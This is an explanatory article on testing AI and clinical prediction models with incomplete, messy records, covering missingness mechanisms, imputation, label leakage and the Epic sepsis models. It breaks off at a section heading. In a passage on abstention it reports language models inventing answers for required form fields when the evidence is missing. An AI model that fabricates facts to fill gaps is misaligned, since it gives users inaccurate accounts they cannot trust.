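# Testing AI systems on incomplete and messy records

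## What counts as a messy record, and what is an edge-case test?

Testing AI systems on incomplete and messy records means measuring how well they work when the data they receive contain gaps, errors and contradictions. A messy record has missing, wrong, contradictory, badly formatted, duplicated or cut-off content. Much of what these systems process at work consists of records, such as patient charts, invoice spreadsheets and taxi trip logs. These become messy when people fill them in hurriedly, forms change from one year to the next, or sensors break. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) describes 35 types of fault that occur in databases and groups them as missing, incorrect or redundant data.

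The invented table below shows five taxi trips from a single day.

| Trip | Pickup | Drop-off | Distance | Fare ($) | Driver's note | Reached database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15/05 08:15 | 15/05 08:45 | 5.3 mi | 18 | Paid by card | 15/05 08:46 |
| A2 | 15/05 09:05 | 15/05 09:30 | | 22 | Paid in cash | 15/05 09:31 |
| A3 | 15/05 10:10 | 15/05 10:35 | 410 mi | −1 | Paid by card | 15/05 10:36 |
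| A4 | May 15, 11:20 am | 15/05 11:40 | 6.4 km | 16 | Passenger left a black umb | 15/05 11:41 |
| A5 | 15/05 13:30 | 15/05 13:05 | 7.0 mi | 24 | Paid by card | 16/05 02:10 |
| A1 | 15/05 08:15 | 15/05 08:45 | 5.3 mi | 18 | Paid by card | 15/05 08:52 |

Only the first row is sound, and the last row is a duplicate of it. Trip A2 has no distance. Trip A3 has a fare of −1, a placeholder value that stands for "unknown". Its distance of 410 miles in 25 minutes is an outlier, since it would require an average speed of 984 miles an hour. Trip A4 has its pickup date in a different format and its distance in kilometres, and its note breaks off in the middle of a word. Trip A5 ends 25 minutes before it starts, though each time is plausible on its own. Its record also arrived late, at 2:10 the next morning, so anyone who totalled the day's takings at midnight would have left it out.

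Real data have the same features. In the trip records published by New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the code 99 means an unknown rate, and in the payment column 4 means a disputed fare and 5 an unknown method of payment (NYC TLC, *Data Dictionary*, 2025). A separate flag marks trips that the vehicle held in memory because it had no connection to the server. Formats can vary too. *TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight table in which 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM may all stand for the same time.

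Placeholders need the most care, because software treats them as data. The four known fares in the table (18, 22, 16 and 24 dollars) add up to 80 and average $20. If a program counts the −1 as a fifth fare, the sum falls to 79 and the average to $15.80, which is 21% too low. If the placeholder had been 9999, the average would have been $2,015.80 and somebody would have noticed. The −1 distorts the average less but is more likely to go unnoticed and end up in a report. Bhadauria and colleagues call such entries disguised missing values, and trace many of them to mandatory fields, where people who can't leave a tax number blank invent one such as 12 345 678 901. If the invented value looks ordinary and occurs only once or twice, it may be impossible to detect.

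Some unusual values are correct. The same catalogue separates errors from indicators of error, and classes outliers as indicators. Its example is a head of security who earns 205,000 in a company where most salaries are between 40,000 and 80,000. That figure needs checking, but it may well be right.

Whether a fault matters also depends on the question being asked. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, call a cell critical when it is both wrong and able to affect the answer. A2's blank distance affects the average fare per mile but not the average fare. How to handle a critical cell depends on whether the correct value can be recovered. An analyst can convert A4's 6.4 kilometres to 4.0 miles and keep the trip in the calculation. Nothing in A2's row shows how far the taxi went, so for a question about distance the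 analyst would normally have to drop that trip.

### Clean benchmarks and edge-case tests

A clean benchmark is a test set whose records are complete and consistent and whose questions all have an answer. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing tests of how language models reason over tables and found that they typically assume clean tables. The data scientists who gathered public tables for RADAR often had to clean and standardise them by hand before using them as a starting point.

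An edge-case test uses inputs that are rare or awkward but that the system can encounter in use. Here those inputs are messy records. Incomplete records are routine, although the particular combination of faults in a given record is rare. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 886 children in a San Francisco intensive care unit and found 18.2% of the data missing. In the breast cancer data used in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025), 2,750 of 3,532 patients had a value for every predictor, so more than a fifth lacked at least one.

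Testers can collect messy records from real use or make them by perturbing clean ones. A perturbation is a deliberate, documented change to a clean record that introduces one kind of mess, such as replacing a $20 fare with −1. Because testers know what changed, they also know how a careful analyst should answer.

Testers then need to break down the results by slice, which is a subset of the test set that shares a condition, such as "blood pressure missing". Suppose 50 of 1,000 test records have no blood pressure reading, and a model handles 930 of the 950 complete records correctly but only 20 of the 50 incomplete ones. It would score 95% overall but 40% on the slice.

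Edge cases are different from attacks. An attacker keeps searching until an input makes the system fail, so a security tester wants to know whether any such input exists. Messy records come from ordinary work, with no intent to cause harm, so how often each kind occurs matters a great deal. A customer who enters a false phone number to protect her privacy has produced an edge case. An applicant who adjusts his stated income until a credit model approves the loan is attacking the model, even if the two entries look equally innocent in the database. The field's terminology can blur this distinction. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models analyse spreadsheets, calls its collection of table edits an "Attack Operator Bank", although the edits include everyday accidents such as a missing column or two columns with the same heading.

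### Why values are absent

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which values are absent. Statisticians distinguish three: missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). Stef van Buuren's textbook explains them using the example of a weighing scale in the section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

If a scale's batteries run out, some weights go unrecorded. Every weight was equally likely to be lost, so the values are missing completely at random (MCAR). The analyst has fewer data, but the loss does not bias them.

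If a scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone records the surface each time, the missing weights are "missing at random" (MAR). The name is misleading because the gaps follow a pattern, but the recorded surface accounts for that pattern. Objects weighed on the same surface all have the same chance of a missing weight, so an analyst can compare them with each other.

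The hard case is a scale that fails more often on heavy objects. Whether a weight is missing then depends on the weight itself, and the values are called missing not at random (MNAR). If four objects weigh 10, 20, 30 and 40 kilograms, their true average is 25. If the scale gives no reading for the heaviest, the other three average 20, and weighing all four again on the same scale will give 20 again. Nobody could detect the error from the recorded weights alone.

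This last kind of gap is common in medicine. A clinician who expects a patient's lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) to be normal does not order the test, so the missing results would mostly have been normal. Digitale and colleagues, who give this example, think that data in health records are likely to be missing not at random. A blank can then carry information about the patient, and some models learn to use that information.

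The scheme goes back to Rubin (1976), *Inference and Missing Data*, a paper on when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps and still reach correct conclusions. Its abstract uses the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random". Textbooks credit the paper with the three-way division, but usage has drifted. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complained that authors use the term inconsistently and sometimes unclearly. Digitale and colleagues count a value as missing completely at random even if its absence depends on other recorded variables, as long as those variables are in the model; van Buuren would call the same case "missing at random". A test report that names a mechanism should therefore define the term.

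### Filling gaps and scoring predictions

Imputation is filling a blank with an estimated value. The simplest method uses the column's average. In an example from *Imputation of missing values*, part of the user guide for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, a column that reads 1, blank, 7 becomes 1, 4, 7. Other methods carry a patient's last measurement forward or predict the missing value from the other fields.

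Other errors in a column can carry over into imputed values. If a program drops the duplicate from the taxi table and fills in A2's distance with the average of the remaining numbers, it treats A3's 410 as correct and A4's 6.4 kilometres as 6.4 miles, and gets 107 miles. Leaving out A3's distance and converting A4's to miles gives an estimate of 5.4 miles.

A missing-value indicator is an extra yes-or-no column that records whether the original value was missing. With it, a model can distinguish a measured 4 from an estimated 4. The scikit-learn documentation recommends adding one when the aim is prediction.

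Tests of models that predict risk often use two measures, AUROC and calibration. AUROC, also called the c-statistic, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has the event (a heart attack, say) than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a model without predictive ability scores 0.5 (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024). Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients given a 20% risk will have the event.

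A model can rank patients well but be badly calibrated. If it predicts double each patient's true risk, patients with risks of 5%, 10% and 20% get predictions of 10%, 20% and 40%. Their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but a hospital that treats everyone above 15% will unnecessarily treat the patient whose true risk is 10%. Published evaluations often don't check calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of ranking and only 36% with one of calibration.

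### Models with fixed fields and models that read anything

These measures suit predictive models, which take a fixed list of fields, such as age, heart rate and lactate, and return a probability or a category. Most scikit-learn models are designed for data in which every entry is a meaningful number, so they cannot learn directly from incomplete data, though some accept blanks. According to Digitale and colleagues, many of the risk models now in clinical use also require complete data. If a field is empty, such a model may stop with an error or return no score, which is a nuisance on a ward but visible to staff. Unless someone has programmed the software to treat a placeholder such as −1 as "unknown", the model computes a risk from it as if it were a measurement, and staff get no warning.

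Language models accept whatever text or files a user supplies, with no required fields. A model given a medical chart with half its pages missing can still write a fluent summary. Tests of these models therefore have to cover abstention, which means declining to answer, asking for the missing fact, or passing the case to a person. A model that always declines would score well on a test made only of unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench for its evaluation, a collection of 20 datasets that includes answerable questions for this reason.

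Language models do not often abstain when a spreadsheet is broken. Shi and colleagues asked eight models questions that could no longer be answered from the files. A justified refusal received full credit, and a warning followed by a guess received half. The best model scored 24.21%.

The answer format also affects whether models invent missing information. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a social media post that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and asked what people thought of it. When answering in prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to characterise the reaction in 98% of trials. When the same question came as a form with a required sentiment field, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to the form stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing answers, but the study's nine open-weight models (models that anyone can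 download and run) still did so in 60 to 100% of trials.

So a fixed-field model usually halts where a language model still produces something, though there are exceptions depending on the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the form without the option in all 40 trials. It instead wrote a paragraph explaining why it could not fill in the fields honestly, which a program waiting for form entries would register as a crash.

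## Why do systems that pass clean tests fail on real records?

A model can score well on a clean benchmark and then do poorly in real use, even if the testers calculated its score correctly. A good average can hide poor results on some kinds of records. The people who assemble a test set often remove awkward records or complete them by hand, and the archive they use may include facts that nobody knew when the decision was due. Training can also produce models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently from one another once the data change.

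### How an average hides a weak slice

Overall accuracy is the sum of each slice's share of the test multiplied by the model's accuracy on that slice. With only two slices, clean and messy, this gives:

overall accuracy = (clean share × accuracy on clean records) + (messy share × accuracy on messy records)

Suppose 95% of the records in a test are clean, and a model handles 92% of the clean records and 52% of the messy ones correctly. Its test score is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52 = 90%. If 40% of the records in real use are messy, its score falls to 0.60 × 92 + 0.40 × 52 = 76%, even though its accuracy on each kind of record hasn't changed. Every extra ten percentage points of messy records lowers the score by 4 points.

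The mix of clean and messy records in the test can also affect which model a buyer chooses. A rival that is right on 90% of clean records and 80% of messy ones would score 89.5% on the same test, half a point below the first model. In use, it would score 86%, ten points above the first model. The test also gives the first model's developers little reason to improve it. Raising its accuracy on messy records from 52% to 72% would add one point to its test score but eight points to its accuracy in use.

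Small slices are also hard to measure. If messy records make up 5% of a 1,000-record test, there are only 50 of them. A model that gets 26 right scores 52% on that slice, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 66%, which is too wide to tell a poor result from a mediocre one.

The calculation is valid only if accuracy within each slice is the same in real use as in the test. It may not be, because the messy records in use can have different faults from those in the test. Accuracy also counts a lucky guess the same as a justified answer, so it overstates how well a model handles records that lack the necessary facts.

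AUROC does not average in this way, because some of the pairs it compares contain one patient with a complete record and one without. A model could rank patients well within each group and still have a poor overall AUROC, for example if it overestimates risk for everyone with a missing blood test. Testers who report AUROC therefore need to calculate it for all patients together as well as for each slice.

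### Testers drop incomplete records

Many tests contain no incomplete records because the testers removed them beforehand. Statisticians call this a complete-case analysis. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a review of 62 studies, found that 30 had done it. In 26 of those 30, the researchers included only patients with complete data. Only 12 studies reported how many people this requirement excluded. The median loss was 11.1%, and one study lost 57.8%.

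External validation, in which researchers test an existing model on new patients, should be a stricter check. But *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a 2014 review, found that 50 of 78 such studies analysed only complete cases or gave no sign of doing otherwise. Of the 78 studies, 42 did not mention missing data, and only 8 reported how many values were missing for each predictor. Reporting may have improved since then. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a 2020 review, found that three quarters of validation studies in that field mentioned missing data, but most of them still analysed only complete cases.

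Deleting incomplete records does little harm if the values are missing completely at random, but in medicine they rarely are. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, warns that people with complete data differ from the rest, and that performance figures based only on them are invalid, whether the model is being developed or validated. The error can go in either direction. Where doctors skip tests that they expect to be normal, the complete records come from the sicker patients. If a patient arrives unconscious and nobody can take a history, the incomplete record may belong to one of the sickest patients.

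For the model in the example above, deleting the messy 5% of test records would raise the test score from 90% to 92%. But the hospital cannot leave out patients with incomplete records, and if they make up 40% of the total, the model will still score 76% there.

### Research data that people completed by hand

Researchers can also keep every patient and look up the missing facts. This gives them better data to learn from, but they then test the system on records that it will never receive in live use. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) documents a case of this in Denmark.

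Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL) is a blood cancer that often needs no treatment at first. The model, CLL-TIM, estimates whether a newly diagnosed patient will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. It combines 28 algorithms, uses 84 variables from up to seven years of history, and gives a confidence level with each prediction. Its developers worked with a research database of 3,720 patients from nine hospitals. When they connected the model to a live record system covering two of those hospitals and tested it on patients diagnosed from 2018 onwards, they found that several of the most important fields were almost empty.

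| Field | What it describes | Missing in research data | Missing in live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binet stage | How far the leukaemia has advanced | 0% | 72.2% |
| FISH result | Chromosome changes in the cancer cells | 0% | 99.5% |
| ECOG status | How well the patient copes with daily life | 0.4% | 100% |
| IGHV status | Whether a certain antibody gene has mutated | 21.1% | 91.1% |
| β2 microglobulin | Level of a blood protein linked to prognosis | 23.6% | 35.8% |

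Doctors had recorded most of these facts, but in parts of the medical record without structured fields. For the research database, people had entered them into structured fields by hand. A colleague reading the live chart could have found the Binet stage, but the software looked for a coded entry and found none. Entering everything by hand takes nearly an hour per patient, so the hospitals could not simply do this for each new case.

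Patients in the research database were missing twice as many laboratory tests as patients in the live data, because some of the other hospitals had fewer results in structured form. But the research data went back ten years on average, while the live laboratory data went back less than one.

Agius and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with outcomes. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On the research data, the model reached 0.56 for 145 patients who had all the main prognostic fields and for whom it was confident. On live data, its confident predictions reached 0.50, but only 276 of the 1,099 patients received one. Across all 1,099 patients, the coefficient was 0.289.

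The fair comparison is between 0.56 and 0.50, since both exclude uncertain predictions. Clinicians would get 0.289 if they acted on every prediction. Among the confident predictions, the additional errors were false alarms. The share of high-risk predictions that proved correct fell from 72% to 58%, while the share of true cases the model caught stayed about the same (75% and 79%).

When the team plotted the percentage of missing data for each patient, the distributions were similar for correct and incorrect predictions. Rejecting records with too many empty fields would therefore have done little good.

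Missing key fields did hurt performance. Among patients with both a Binet stage and an IGHV status, the coefficient was 0.457 for all predictions and 0.715 for the confident ones. Agius and colleagues think this is because Binet stage was never missing during development, so the model had no examples to teach it to manage without it. This is a case of missingness shift, where the pattern of missing values and the reasons for it change between testing and use.

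The 0.715 comes from 31 patients. The model made about four errors, and two more errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.59, close to the research figure. The published confidence interval of 0.712 to 0.719 is far too narrow for so few people, since even the 145 research patients gave an interval of 0.42 to 0.70. Patients whose doctors had filled in both fields may also have been easier to predict than the others.

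Missing fields can't explain everything that changed, either. The patients in the live data were somewhat older, and 40.6% of them had an infection or needed treatment within two years, compared with 33% in the research data. A mistake in translating units or field names is a less likely explanation, because the team had run the model on the same patients in both databases and corrected the mappings until the risks, confidence levels and main risk factors matched.

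CLL-IPI, the standard risk score for this leukaemia, requires all five of its variables, so doctors could have computed it for only 7 of the 1,099 patients. Estimating the Binet stage and IGHV status where they were missing would have raised the number to 32. CLL-TIM produced a prediction for every patient, though only a quarter of its predictions were high-confidence. A test restricted to complete records would have compared the two tools on less than 1% of the patients.

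Agius and colleagues report that Binet stage was available for 28% of patients in one part of the paper and 17.8% in another, so the percentages need some caution. Most patients lacked it by either figure. Hospital staff have since begun entering the stage and IGHV status in structured fields, which may improve the predictions without any change to the model.

### Facts recorded after the decision was due

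An archived record can also include data that arrived too late for the model to use. A model that had to estimate the day's takings at midnight could not have used trip A5, which arrived later, but a tester working from the finished taxi table would include the trip without noticing this. Researchers call this label leakage when the late data reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

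Hospital diagnosis codes are a common source of label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is meant to predict. Coders usually assign the codes for billing after the patient has gone home, and the codes carry no time stamp, so they are generally unsuitable as inputs for live predictions (*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, 2025). Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, 2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. All three had an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than the scores of published models that used the same database and much more of each record.

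The codes most strongly linked to death included "brain death", "cardiac arrest" and "encounter for palliative care". One model also relied on a code for a superficial corneal injury, which, like the other codes, would only be available afterwards. The researchers suspect that this code pointed to survival, because staff who have time to record a scratched eye probably have a stable patient.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 much-cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that stay, although the database's documentation warns against it. The review does not show how much the codes inflated each result. Some codes, such as one for long-standing diabetes, describe conditions doctors would have known about on admission. The review also covers only one family of databases, so the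 rate may differ elsewhere.

The performance gap between archived and live data can be small if a team prepares for it. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. Data took between a day and a week to reach the research database the team had used to develop the model, so for live use they built a separate feed with a delay of less than eight hours. The AUROC was 0.778 on archived data from 2019–20 and 0.767 on 26,864 live hospital stays in 2020–21, a difference well within the margin of error. The predicted probabilities worsened more clearly. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, rose from 0.163 to 0.189 (lower is better).

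The patients had also changed between the two years, partly because of the pandemic. To separate the causes, Ötles and colleagues compared the live year's data with the version of that year that later appeared in the research database. Both versions cover the same patients, so any difference in the model's performance must come from how and when the data arrived. A difference in performance between two archived years comes from the patients or their care. The team attributed most of the gap to data handling.

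### The Epic sepsis models

Timing has mattered more for a model that many American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the first version in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

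Outside researchers found lower figures. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that a team at the university tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies at 11 sites and got 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

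Even a correct alert may come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Only 14.7% of the sepsis cases in the analysis had an alert in the six hours before the sepsis began.

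In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether a sepsis prediction model was picking up signs of the disease or signs that a doctor already suspected it. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Those orders go into the record, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that counts every prediction up to that point therefore includes many made after the doctor had acted.

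The team scored the same model three times using 77,582 hospital stays, with a stricter cut-off each time. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders.

| Predictions counted | Epic model: AUROC | Epic model: sepsis cases flagged | Epic model: flagged stays with sepsis | Comparison model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
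| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | Not reported |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Before treatment, the Epic model ranked patients no better than chance. Its performance fell partly because records contain less at an earlier stage. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on file when treatment began and 79 when they met the criteria. The comparison model, which did not use orders, still lost 0.09 when the cut-off moved from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, while the Epic model lost 0.15. This suggests that thinner records explain roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's loss and its reliance on doctors' suspicions explains the other 0.06. The estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways and all the data come from one hospital.

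Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It has a different design, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on live data from 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 under the ordinary cut-off.

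This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on doctors' suspicions, but it is not quite conclusive, because staff were already receiving the model's alerts. An alert may have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

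### Which part of the gap comes from the records?

Missing data still limit the second version. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, it caught about 42% of all cases. Hospitals should know that the 60% figure excludes these patients, although an earlier warning might not have helped many of them because they met the sepsis criteria almost on arrival.

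Some of the variation between hospitals comes from differences in their patients. The second version did best at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres, where more of it began later in the stay. Sepsis that starts in hospital tends to be more complicated and harder to predict. Laboratory speed also differs between hospitals, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the variation is due to patients.

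Different definitions of sepsis explain another part of the drop in performance. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had measured different things. None of these studies reran Epic's original patients under the Michigan definition, so they don't show exactly how much of the fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 came from the difference in definitions.

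How researchers count predictions can matter just as much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. It was 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The model and the hospitals were the same in both analyses, so the drop came from the scoring method alone.

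Thresholds cannot explain any of these differences in AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but they do affect what staff experience. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, even with perfect records.

### Models that tie on a clean test

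In the cases so far, a better test set would have revealed the model's problem. But two models with the same score may also have learned different things. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers set aside for testing from the same source as the training data. The procedure picks one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

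Suppose a hospital measures most patients' creatinine, a sign of kidney function, in the morning, and repeats the test at night only for patients the doctors are worried about. One model might learn to rely on the creatinine values, and another on whether a test was ordered at 3 am. Both could score well on that hospital's past records. At a hospital that tests everyone at night, the second model would raise constant false alarms.

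D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in models that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 models, with five random seeds for each of three types of neural network. A random seed is a number that determines the arbitrary starting values of training. On the ordinary test, the models performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms.

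The researchers then altered the test records in two steps. First they shifted each patient's timeline, so that a morning blood test might appear to have been taken in the evening. Next they also removed the blood tests not directly related to kidney injury, keeping a basic panel of seven. The models' scores fell and spread further apart, most of all after both changes. Two models that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of their flipped decisions were for different patients or at different times.

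Some fall in performance was to be expected, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests held information about the patients. That would not explain why models with the same design and training data were affected so differently. Leaked diagnosis codes, by contrast, would tend to cause similar errors in every model that learned from them.

The same thing happened with text. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. The versions' accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on the ordinary test, but by considerably more on sentences with spelling errors. A version's rank on the ordinary test correlated only moderately with its rank on misspelt text (about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order), and hardly at all with its rank on most other kinds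 of altered sentence.

These models are small and old by current standards, but the difficulty does not depend on size, because a test can only distinguish models on the kinds of record it contains. A result on messy records therefore applies only to the trained model that produced it. Another model from the same training procedure needs its own test, even if it has the same score on clean data. A less fragile model can also be just as accurate. When the researchers trained a model on the kidney data without the time stamps, it did just as well on the ordinary test.

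## When is a blank field itself informative, and what happens when that changes?

A blank field is informative when the fact that it is blank helps predict the outcome. Doctors often skip a test, such as lactate, when they expect a normal result, so patients without a result are often healthier than those with one. A model can become more accurate by learning this pattern, but the gain lasts only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons.

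In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this effect informative presence. They use "informative observation" for its equivalent over time, when the pattern of repeated measurements carries the information.

### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied the records of 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals in 2005–06. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they checked whether simply having the test on file was linked to being alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found a link for 233 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine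 check-ups.

The white blood cell count shows how much the circumstances of a test can matter. An abnormal count can be a sign of infection, an autoimmune disorder or leukaemia, and on average patients with an abnormal count did worse. But the order reverses for some combinations of timing and result:

| When the count took place | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
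| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely see healthy people at 4 am, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried. Many of the early-morning tests came from patients already in hospital, which explained some but not all of the link between the hour of a test and survival.

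Agniel and colleagues then built two simple models for each test, one using the result and the other using the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. For 174 tests, at least one of these models improved on a model with only age, sex and race, and for 118 of those (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did. Much of this advantage came from the time since the previous test. When the researchers used a single measurement per patient, and so had no interval to include, the hour was the best single predictor for 104 of 248 tests and the numerical result for 106.

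Each of these models used only one kind of test and left out diagnoses, drugs and smoking, so timing might not predict better than results in a full clinical model. But they show that a model trained on raw hospital records can use a strong signal that comes from the staff and not directly from the patient's body. Researchers can mistake this signal for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first thought was biological. Later work traced at least part of it to staff taking more samples from the sicker patients.

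### How a model uses the blanks

The simplest way for a model to use this signal is through a missing-value indicator. Take a logistic regression, a standard risk model, with one blood value as its input. The software writes 0 wherever the value is missing, and the indicator is 1 for a blank and 0 otherwise. The model is then:

log-odds of the outcome = a + (b × blood value) + (c × indicator)

The model predicts a risk of a + (b × blood value) for a patient with a test result, and a + c for every patient without one. Training sets c so that a + c matches the average risk of the patients who had no result in the training data. If doctors skipped the test mostly for healthy people, a blank will lower the predicted risk.

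*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes two risks that a model might estimate. One depends only on the recorded values, and the other also depends on which fields are blank. The paper's example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners, a question that someone with a brain injury may be unable to answer. If the field is blank, the first risk is the average for all patients, and the second is the higher average for patients who did not answer. Any recorded answer, even a yes, is slightly reassuring because it means the patient could speak.

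An estimate that uses which fields are blank draws on more information than one that ignores the blanks, so at its best it is at least as accurate. It is also easier to learn, because every training record shows the recorded values and the empty fields. Ignoring the blanks properly requires knowing how the missing values relate to the outcome. Nobody has seen those values, so the analyst must assume something about why they are missing, and the data cannot fully confirm that assumption.

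A blank field can be a sign of better or worse health, and it is not always obvious which. In Catoire and colleagues' data on 678 accident victims in Bordeaux, 48 of the 121 patients (40%) whose field for low blood oxygen was blank had severe injuries, compared with 99 of the 557 (18%) whose field was filled in. Catoire and colleagues suggest that emergency staff may skip an oxygen reading when a patient looks stable, but an analyst who took a blank as a sign of milder injury would have been wrong in this dataset.

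The same data give only weak evidence that using the blanks improved predictions. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of available fields, a method from Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2020), *Missing data and prediction*. These models had a Brier score of 0.165 (lower is better), against 0.228 for a model that filled the blanks and ignored where they had been. However, 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, and predicting a 21.7% risk for everyone would have scored 0.170. That is barely worse than the separate models and better than the model that filled the blanks.

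### A simulation in which only the blanks change

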